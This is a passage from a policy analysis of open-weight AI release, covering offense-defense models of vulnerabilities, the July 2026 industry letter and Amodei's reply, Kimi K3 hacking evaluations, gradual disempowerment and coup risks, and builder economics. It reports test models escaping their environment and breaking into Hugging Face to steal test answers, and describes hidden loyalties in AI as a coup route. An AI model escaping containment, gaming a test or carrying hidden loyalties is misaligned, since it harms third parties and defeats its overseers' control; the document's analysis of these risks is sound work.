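- Does a good defence exist? A programmer who knows about a flaw can usually repair it, but some viruses, such as HIV, have defeated decades of vaccine research.
- How quickly and cheaply can the defence reach everyone who needs it? A website can fix its own code for all its visitors at once, while a faulty lock has to be replaced door by door.

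Publication most helps people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe describe as being in a "Goldilocks zone". Published weights are especially useful to people who can run a model but can't afford to train one. Among defenders, too, publication helps a small security team more than it helps a large technology company such as Facebook, which may already have made the same discovery.

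Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, which is a stricter test than marginal risk. They would not accept the argument, common among builders, that a release is justified because somebody else would soon have published something similar.

Software does well on all three questions. Flaws are fairly easy to find, so attackers may already know about them. Programmers can often write a fix (a "patch") within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. This is why security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to fix them.

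In other fields, defenders benefit less from shared knowledge. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Shared knowledge favors attackers even more in nuclear engineering, since the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a stronger bunker.

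Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble the locks more than the software. Their example was a fraud in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software could try to detect fake voices, but it might have to listen to everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

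The earlier worry was about models that imitate people, and it still applies to voice fraud. Today's models also find and exploit flaws in software, where defenders have more advantages than they do against imitation, so hacking needs a separate analysis.

### Why the balance can shift

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that giving both attackers and defenders better tools can help attackers at first and defenders later. One of their examples is the search for "zero-days", flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not.

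Let N be the number of flaws in a system, A the number that attackers find and D the number that defenders find and fix. If the two sides search independently, each flaw the attackers find has a (N − D)/N chance of being one the defenders missed. The expected number of zero-days is therefore:

zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

Better tools for finding flaws help attackers at first, because attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws when their tools are weak. Once defenders have found most of the flaws, attackers have few left to find first. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, defenders will on average have found one of the attackers' 10, which leaves nine zero-days (flaws that only the attackers have found). If each side finds 50, there are 25 zero-days. If each finds 90, there are nine again, and if each finds all 100, there are none.

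The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers write new code every day, so defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that highly optimised tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defenders. An AI model that everybody can download might have that effect, since attackers and defenders would search with the same tool.

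The formula also shows why it matters who had the model before publication. Suppose defenders already use a strong closed model and have found 60 of the 100 flaws, while attackers with older tools have found 10. That leaves four zero-days. If the builder then publishes the model and attackers also find 60, there are 24 zero-days, and the defenders have gained nothing because they already had the model. If instead both sides had only older tools and were each finding 10 flaws, publishing a model that let both find 95 would cut the number of zero-days from nine to about five.

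In this simple model, defenders always do best when only they have the strong tool. In practice, a builder that chooses who counts as a defender will leave out many actual defenders.

### Vaccines are not patches

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later work, but their reasoning suggests that defenders are in a worse position against them. Defenders regain the advantage only if they can cover nearly every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that this was possible with missile defence, for example, because a ship cannot surround itself with interceptors. In their model, when both sides add missiles, more of the attacker's missiles hit the ship.

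To cover every point of attack in biology, defenders would need protection against each pathogen someone might plausibly make, and would have to get it to everyone at risk. AI might help scientists design a vaccine quickly, but they would still have to test it, factories would have to make billions of doses, and health workers would have to administer them. A software company can write a patch once and copy it at almost no cost, whereas each dose of a vaccine takes about as much material and nursing time as the first.

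Attackers also face physical obstacles. The 2025 laboratory trial found that beginners with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete the main steps of making a virus. These obstacles help defenders in biology but not in hacking, where a working attack can be copied like any other file. Defenders would lose this advantage if models got better at guiding laboratory work. An attacker also has to succeed only once, while the defence has to reach millions of people.

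Defences such as good masks, clean indoor air and checks on who orders synthetic DNA work against many pathogens and can be ready in advance. They make wide access to biological knowledge less dangerous, provided governments put them in place before the knowledge spreads.

### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 this became a public dispute between companies. Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3, and press reports suggested that some American officials wanted to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The other signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, the security company CrowdStrike and the investor Andreessen Horowitz.

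Most of the letter is about the economy. The signatories argue that open-weight models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training their own models, lower prices, and save customers from depending on one supplier. They want the government to give researchers more access to compute and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a common technique, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

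On security, they concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the builder's loss of control. But they think prohibition is the wrong response, for these reasons:

- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.
- More people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.
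- Closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot see. If everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

They compare this with open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison works for flaws in a bank's software, because the bank wants the repaired version and will install it. It works less well for dangerous abilities in an AI model. If a researcher discovers that a model gives good advice on making a virus, the builder can publish a safer version, but someone who wants to make the virus will keep the old one.

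The point about defenders is stronger, but it does not quite establish that everyone needs the weights, since a hosted model that helped defenders would give them comparable ability. The argument's strength depends on whether closed builders provide that help.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied within days. Some people had accused the company of seeking a ban to protect its business, but he denied wanting one and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a "public good". He also thought the rumoured ban would do nothing about misuse, because law-abiding American companies are not the ones likely to misuse a model.

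He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely".

His main example was biology. He fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He wrote that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

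Amodei proposes mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Testers would check whether models have dangerous abilities in hacking or biology and whether they behave as intended. He thinks tests, rather than assumptions, should settle whether open models pose a higher risk and whether builders can reduce it. China would have to take part for this to work.

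Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run downloaded models, and several other signatories publish such models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But their positions are closer than the public quarrel suggested. Like Amodei, the letter calls for rigorous evaluation, and he does not oppose publishing models that pass. But the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants to find the danger before any harm occurs. For the reasons given earlier, his approach works better for catastrophes and theirs for common crimes.

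Testing cannot fully settle whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more, because the answer depends as much on how quickly hospitals install patches and factories make vaccines as on the model itself. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker and, with more effort, how much it helps a defender.

### What the test of Kimi K3 found

The day before the letter, NIST, the American standards agency, published the results of a test of this kind. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes had examined Kimi K3's hacking ability while the model was available only through hosted services, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights.

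The tests were the 32-step network attack and ExploitBench, both described earlier. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. It gives credit for each stage reached, and the last stage is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
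| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the top two |
| Full exploits from 41 browser flaws | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was therefore well behind the best closed models, but ahead of GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, which reached step 11 on average. Defenders with the closed models would have had a clear advantage in July over attackers with only K3.

But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3, as noted earlier, did not refuse. A criminal who can't get around those safeguards may therefore get more help from K3 than from a closed model.

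K3's single success matters more than its average result. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had told it to and given it a way in. The simulated network was undefended and its designers had left a route through it, so the test is weak evidence of what K3 could do to a well-run bank. But many real organisations are not well run, and an attacker who can afford to run K3 against a hundred of them does not need it to succeed every time.

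The results also went out of date quickly. By December, K3.1 Pro had matched a restricted closed model from June, and closed models had moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. The two OpenAI models, again with their safeguards off, broke into it in every completed run. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a typical success with the newer model cost $168, and its fastest success took a little over five hours.

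### When closed models refused to help

The best evidence for the letter's argument about defenders comes from Hugging Face, which signed the letter. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but did not know who was behind it. The attacker had taken thousands of actions over a weekend and moved through several groups of the company's computers. To understand what had happened, the security team had to review more than 17,000 log entries, and they turned to leading closed models for help.

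The models' filters blocked the team's requests, which had to include large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", in an account that Willison (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. The team switched to GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own machines, and used it for the analysis. The company then removed the intruder and closed the security hole it had used.

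Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders in the middle of an attack cannot have tools that refuse to look at the evidence or flag their accounts. Open models, he said, let them work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security". Willison similarly worried that restrictions meant to make people safer were having the opposite effect.

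The facts support Delangue on an important point, though his view is unsurprising given that his company is built around open models. A filter that judges only the text of a request will often mistake defenders for attackers, because both handle the same malicious code. An attacker who is refused can rephrase the request or use another model, but a defender with only hours to respond may not have time to do either.

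The case also suggests that defenders do not always need the most capable model. GLM-5.2 was worse at hacking than K3 and far worse than the best closed models, but it was good enough to read logs. A company that had kept a copy ready would have lost no time. A company that runs the model itself does not need to send the records of a break-in to anyone else.

Still, one case cannot show that open weights help defenders more than attackers. The attacker was a closed builder's own software, so the incident doesn't show how criminals use open models. Closed builders could also verify their customers and give security teams a version that refuses less. That would have helped Hugging Face if a builder had approved the company before the attack. A small company that never thought to apply would still face refusals, so a downloadable model would be a useful fallback.

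### More attacks in the autumn

For most of 2026, the surge in AI-assisted attacks that officials expected did not appear, even though software makers were fixing flaws at record rates. But on November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

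The attackers were using software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion with little supervision. Security testers originally built such tools to find weaknesses in their clients' networks. The most prominent was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

The tools need a model to run on, and the NCSC said that attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to somebody else's hosted model without permission. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An AI agent can try every possible way into a system, learn immediately from each failure and keep going all night.

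The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and the NCSC said ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. A company that watches its network could also have spotted them easily, though future tools may be harder to detect.

The report is good evidence that attackers are using open models, but much weaker evidence that publishing those models caused the rise. The NCSC did not say how many attacks there were, or how many involved open models and how many resold access. Capable open-weight models were available before September, so the attack software may have mattered more than any model. Open models probably made the attacks cheaper, though some of the attackers would likely have managed without them.

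In the 2000s, programs such as Metasploit, which automated parts of hacking, raised fears similar to those about AI now, according to a guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. Attackers did use them, but so did defenders, and they became standard equipment. The commentary's forecast is that AI will follow the same course, after a period in which some organisations may be exposed before they can respond.

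### Why slow patchers fare worst

The harm an organisation suffers in that period depends largely on how quickly it installs fixes. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as defenders find it. In reality, the software's maker finds the flaw and issues a patch, which each customer then has to install. If an organisation has installed only half of the available patches, attackers can use A × (N − D/2) / N flaws against it.

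| Flaws that each side finds, out of 100 | Usable against an organisation with every patch | Usable against one with half the patches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

The two organisations are in nearly the same position when tools are weak. As tools improve, the careful one eventually becomes safe, while the slow one becomes steadily easier to attack. Better AI for both sides therefore helps some defenders and harms others. The real difference may be larger than in the table, because attackers can use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes.

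Even state-sponsored hackers often get in through flaws that already have patches, according to the NCSC's annual review. The agency's head, Richard Horne, blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", with organisations running unsupported systems and delaying upgrades to save money. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that some companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update, and that the developers of Linux, which most servers run on, patched more than a thousand in a month. Each fix makes Linux safer for people who install it, but adds work for IT departments that were already behind.

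AI could in principle install the patches too, but this work is harder to automate. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explained why in September, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). A successful break-in gives an attacking program a clear signal that it has worked, which defensive work often lacks. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the company it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each step. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", at least for now.

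Finding more flaws does not help an organisation that cannot fix the ones it knows about. The NCSC warned in other guidance, summarised in Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, that searching for flaws with AI could make security worse if nobody has a process for dealing with the results. So giving every hospital a free model that is excellent at finding flaws would not by itself make hospitals safer. Many would gain more from staff, money and newer machines.

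The NCSC still expects defenders to have the lasting advantage, because they own the systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. But it says they will have to invest to gain it, and they may have little time to do so. KBY Technologies reports that the agency expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of the latest closed ones during 2027, and that it now wants organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours. An organisation that takes weeks to patch would be exposed whether attackers used an open model or a closed one.

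### What resold access says about closed models

The resellers described in the NCSC's report can give criminals access to closed models. A reseller opens or steals accounts on a hosted service and passes other people's requests through them for a fee. The builder sees the reseller's account but not the customers behind it. If the builder bans the account, the reseller can move those customers to another one.

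Of the three limits on access described at the start, resale mainly defeats the limit on who may use a model. It also weakens the limit on what people may use the model for, but requests still pass through the builder's imperfect filters, and the builder can look for suspicious patterns. The builder can also still withdraw access, and when it finds a reseller's account, it can cut off all of the reseller's customers at once.

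Resale reduces the marginal risk of open weights, because publishing a weaker open model adds less to what a criminal can do if they can already rent a strong closed one illegally. The open model still adds something, because it comes with no middleman who might cheat, no filter and no account that could disappear during an attack.

Builders of closed models can do more to limit resale of access than to limit downloads of open models. They can check customers' identities, look for single accounts with the activity of many users, and share information about resellers with each other. But stricter checks also take up legitimate users' time and reduce their privacy. Some of those users will be defenders, like Hugging Face's security team, who may decide that an open model is less trouble.

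## What would wide access do to work and political power?

Wide access to AI could change society greatly even if nobody used it to commit a crime. It keeps people from depending on one company or government for AI, and makes it harder for a small group to seize power by keeping the technology to itself. But it does little to stop employers from replacing workers with AI, or governments from neglecting citizens whose work they no longer need. Both could happen with closed models too, and in either case the owners of the most compute stand to gain the most.

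### Private AI for dissidents

Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, argues for open weights in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). He imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest and needs AI to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers, where staff could read them, spies could steal them or a government could demand them. She can keep her plans on her own laptop by running an open-weight model there, and she doesn't need a credit card from a trusted bank to do it. Gladstein says that requirement shuts billions of people out of closed models.

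The foundation worked with dozens of activists over the past year. Some used AI to write apps for families of jailed dissidents, or tools for communicating when the internet is down. These cases show that AI helps groups with many ideas and few staff. They are weaker evidence for open weights because, as Gladstein concedes, models small enough for a phone cannot yet power the assistants activists need.

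Secret police can also download open weights, whereas the builder of a closed model could refuse to serve them. China can train its own models, so its government would lose little if weights were withheld. A poorer dictatorship gains far more from free weights, and so does a dissident.

Businesses and foreign governments have their own reasons to worry about relying on closed models. According to Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren’t Enough*, the US government used an export-control order to force Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fully offline. A customer with a downloaded model could have kept using it. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* asks why anyone in the world would let a single American company or government control their relationship to such a powerful technology.

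### How sole control could help a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a head of state or the head of an AI company would need far fewer willing people to seize power.

This could happen in several ways. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the strongest AI to itself and use it for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

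Wide access helps most against the last of these, because rivals, courts and journalists would have similar tools. But the protection is incomplete as long as open-weight models lag closed ones by months and builders have stronger models that nobody outside has seen. Publishing weights also lets outsiders look for hidden loyalties, but an army could still use a privately altered copy.

Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the strongest capabilities with several independent bodies that can check one another. This is far more limited than publishing the weights, but it would provide much of the same protection against a coup without giving criminals those capabilities, provided the bodies are independent of anyone who might attempt one.

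### When institutions no longer need people

Both arguments so far are about someone who wants power over others. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody plans it and every AI system does what its owner asks. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
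2. People keep these systems on their side through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems cannot run without their work.
3. If AI does the work instead, people lose much of this influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, such as selling addictive products, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when rich companies lobby for laws that make them richer.
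6. If all the systems drift in this way, people may end up unable to change their direction, or even to secure what they need to live.

The economy shows how the second and third steps work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which they earn because companies need their work. But AI can work around the clock, and a company can copy it for the price of the computing. A company that insists on human staff or close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, so even a reluctant employer has to follow. As wages shrink, people account for a smaller share of spending and have less influence on what the economy produces.

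The change could start before AI is good enough to do the work. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and employers will spend less on teaching it. The remaining workers are then easier to replace.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live comfortably on investments or state payments but make fewer and fewer decisions. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy is rich.

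Governments depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers and officials. A ruler cannot mistreat the population too badly if the army is drawn from it, and individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated police and weapons would remove that limit, and governments would adopt them partly because they feared rival states would do so first. Harmful ideologies have faced a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would be weaker if AI systems wrote and spread most of what people read.

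Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would shift the problem from the economy to the state. People would rely on the government for income while it no longer needed their taxes.

The argument describes incentives but does not measure their strength. Its least certain assumption is that voters and lawmakers will fail to stop the process while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries that hold back would fall behind. That is plausible if AI brings a large economic or military advantage and governments cannot agree on limits. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Strikes, elections or a war could interrupt it.

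### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at how a company would replace its staff. In the 2000s, a manager who bought laptops still needed analysts to use them. They imagine a manager in 2030 who can buy an AI system that does a junior analyst's job better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. Few managers would dismiss everyone at once, but most would stop hiring juniors. As the AI improved, more senior jobs would disappear too, until only the top executives were left, and eventually perhaps not even them. Drago and Laine call that last stage the most speculative, and accept that regulation, unions and sceptical investors could slow the process.

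Drago and Laine's larger claim is that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that lives on oil depends less on its people for money, and such countries often do worse for their citizens than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". Drago and Laine expect AI profits to have the same effect, except that AI would also replace the people who run the oil wells, the ministries and the army.

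Some people object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that this demand would not keep schools funded. Governments fund schools partly because educated workers pay more tax later, and that return would disappear.

The history of oil states only partly supports them. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, provides a high standard of living.

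So a government that doesn't depend on its citizens for income won't necessarily neglect them. Eibl and Hertog think rulers' policies depend on the threats they see to their own survival. If so, people have more to fear from the automation of police and armies than from the automation of office work, because a government that cannot be voted out or overthrown has little reason to share its wealth.

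Drago and Laine also suggest testing their prediction by tracking how much of government revenue comes from company taxes. In 2022, the average was 11.5% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If company taxes, mostly from AI, rose towards the share that oil provides in Norway, or the 75% it provides in Saudi Arabia, they would take that as a sign that the curse had begun.

### Which steps depend on open release?

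These changes can all happen without downloadable models, since an employer can replace staff with a subscription to a closed one. Open release mainly affects the price, who keeps the profits and who can be refused access.

| Step | With closed models only | What open release changes |
|---|---|---|
| Employers replace workers | They buy a hosted service | Lower prices may make replacement worthwhile sooner |
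| Profits replace wages | Builders and owners of compute take a large share | Builders take less, and businesses that use the models keep more |
| The state lives on AI profits | It taxes a few very large companies | It may have to tax more, smaller ones |
| The state automates its police and army | It needs a willing builder or its own model | Any state with enough compute can do it |
| Citizens organise against the state | The builder can read their requests or cut them off | They can work in private if they have a strong enough computer |

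Lower AI prices could help or harm workers. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, argues that AI will spread through the whole economy because of free models. One founder told him that open models had cut his AI bill from $800 a month to nothing. Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, replaced Claude Sonnet with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money, and some large companies have begun to ration their use of closed models. Start-ups can spend the savings on better products or lower prices. But cheaper AI also reduces the highest wage worth paying a person for work that AI can do.

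Drago and Laine want open models because they lower prices. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they imagine a system that can do most of a skilled job for $20,000 a year. At that price, an employer could afford to replace a worker with it, but most people could not afford one of their own. Competition from open models would end that situation sooner. People could also fine-tune models with their own knowledge and stay useful by directing them.

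Drago and Laine hope this will give societies a few more years to strengthen their democracies while workers still have bargaining power, but they do not expect it to keep people employable forever. They also think defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks are essential to the plan, since governments would probably respond to a catastrophe by putting AI under central control. By their reasoning, publishing a model that enabled such an attack could bring about the concentration of power they want to prevent.

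### Equal weights, unequal compute

Even when everyone has the same weights, how much work each person can get from them depends on money. At Runpod's price of $71.92 an hour, someone with $100 a month can run Kimi K3 on a rented machine for about 83 minutes. A company with $100 million a month can rent a million times as much machine time, enough to keep about 1,900 of those machines running day and night.

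A million times the compute may not bring a million times the benefit. One simple way to express this is:

advantage = (compute of the richer user / compute of the poorer user)^a

Here *a* stands for how much extra compute helps. If *a* is 1, the company's advantage is a million to one. If *a* is ½, it is a thousand to one, and if *a* is ¼, about 32 to one. Nobody knows the true value, and it surely varies by task. *The Intelligence Curse* makes a similar point about buying stronger AI, and identifies no general argument that returns to intelligence rise or fall. Returns can be very high in a race, such as trading shares or making a discovery first, but they are low when someone lacks a crucial fact or must wait for a physical process.

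A tenant may therefore understand a lease nearly as well as a property company does, but she would still be at a disadvantage in a long lawsuit against it. Zuckerberg expects courts to be fairer if everyone has a superintelligent lawyer, but a rich opponent could run thousands of them to search every earlier case and rehearse every argument.

Access to closed models is unequal in the same way, because their customers also pay for what they use. For someone with little money, the cheapest way to use a large open model is usually a hosted service, which pools requests from many customers. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, $100 buys over six million of them if the questions are short. But the dissident would again be sending her plans to somebody else's computers. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep a data centre's owner from seeing a customer's work,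 could reduce that problem.

A company that builds a model can lack the compute to make full use of it. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let companies with more chips serve those customers. The chip supplier Nvidia has also gained influence over model distribution by acquiring the download site Hugging Face, according to Journal of Democracy.

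Data and capital are unevenly distributed too. Two insurers can download the same model, but the one with thirty years of claims data can train it to price risks better. Drago and Laine fear that once money can buy any amount of skilled AI labour, those who are already rich will stay rich, because nobody will be able to rise through talent. But Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge about England's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This precedent offers some hope to ambitious newcomers, but much less to people whose only asset is their labour.

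### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society more slowly, over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually as people learned to use them.

In slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as a language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Some people adopt the products early, and society eventually adapts to what the products make possible. We can learn about the first stage from tests of a model, but very little about whether a product built on the model is useful.

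On this view, publishing weights mainly speeds up the step from model to product. A hospital that downloads Kimi K3 still has to connect it to patient records, satisfy regulators, train nurses and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories likewise took decades to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a steam engine.

Surveys from late 2026 support the claim that adoption is slow. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies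 reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

Four years after ChatGPT appeared, most American businesses do not use AI, and most employees who use it don't use it every day. This is hard to reconcile with a sudden collapse of office work. But these surveys count users, so a company that uses AI to avoid hiring ten graduates counts the same as one that uses it to tidy up emails. Drago and Laine's theory predicts that entry-level hiring will fall first, so hiring figures would test it better. Figures from computing and publishing firms would be the most useful, since those firms adopted AI earliest.

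The later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that the social effects of a technology are hard to predict from the technology alone. Many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, and that risk has not materialised, whereas the spread of AI companions surprised most observers. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell concludes from this that laws written now to prevent the harms of AGI would probably target the wrong problems.

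The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* never depended on speed, so slow adoption does not refute it. As the forum essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, a change can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Electricity took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when AI can do the rest too. Adoption figures from a period when AI can't do so reliably will not answer that question.

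Slow change does give people time to react, but the two sides disagree about how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view favours waiting until the effects are clearer. Drago and Laine want to act early, while workers can still strike and the state still needs its taxpayers, because both groups would have less power to demand reforms later. Their worry is a good reason to pass laws that would be useful whether or not most jobs disappear, such as limits on secret political spending and rules to keep people in charge of companies. It is a weaker reason for expensive measures that make sense only if most jobs do disappear.

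### Ball's warning about state-provided AI

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks open models could concentrate power in the state. He argued this after trying Kimi K3, in a July 17, 2026 post on X that onusoz (2026) reproduces in full. Ball might accept publishing a model as risky as K3, but he objects to a world in which open models dominate.

He first argues that if a free model soon matches every expensive one, investors will spend less on building AI. He expects the government to pay for progress instead, making AI a public service. He calls this "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape". As evidence, he says that when he worked in government, many supporters of open models lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups would have used it to train models and then given them away.

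The danger Ball describes is real, though he works for a company that sells closed models. A government that paid for all advanced AI could decide which languages, political views and military uses the next model would support. Publishing that model would limit the government's power somewhat, because citizens could alter their copies and keep them after an election, but they would still depend on the government for a better model.

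Closed models do not guarantee independence from the state either, since the export-control order took Anthropic's models offline for its customers. Ball also sees this danger, and wrote in a June essay quoted by Willison (2026) that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred companies a government approves. Yet in his July post he suggested that the Trump administration's best strategy would be to have agencies issue vague warnings about Chinese open models, and said the warnings "needn't be that well justified". Such warnings would also give officials a great deal of power over which AI people use.

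In a later debate, Ball said he thought open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones do, but slow the improvement of the best models by discouraging investment (cloudmagazin, 2026). Frank would dispute the first claim, since the start-ups he describes adopted open models to save money. If Ball is right about the second, open release would delay AI that can do most people's jobs, which someone worried about gradual disempowerment might welcome. Both that delay and the state takeover Ball fears depend on his assumption that builders cannot recover the cost of a model once others can get something similar for free.

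## Can builders earn money from models they give away?

Builders can recover some of the cost of a model they publish, so Dean Ball's assumption is too strong. They can sell something else that the free model makes more valuable, charge for running the model, or claim a share of what large hosting companies earn from it. But the leading Chinese builders, which mostly publish their weights, together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, though open weights explain only part of that difference.

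### Why publish a costly model?

Companies usually give one product away in order to sell another.

| Motive | Example | How the free model pays |
|---|---|---|
| Selling chips | Nvidia | Everyone who runs a model needs chips |
| Selling cloud services | Alibaba | Customers who don't want to run its Qwen models themselves can rent them from Alibaba |
| Weakening a leader | Meta | Cheap alternatives limit what rivals can charge, while advertising pays Meta's own bills |
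| Attracting developers and staff | OpenAI in its first years, Chinese start-ups now | Outsiders build tools for the model, and researchers want to work on it |
| Entering foreign markets | Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai | Foreign customers can try the model without sending data to China, and some later pay for the hosted version |

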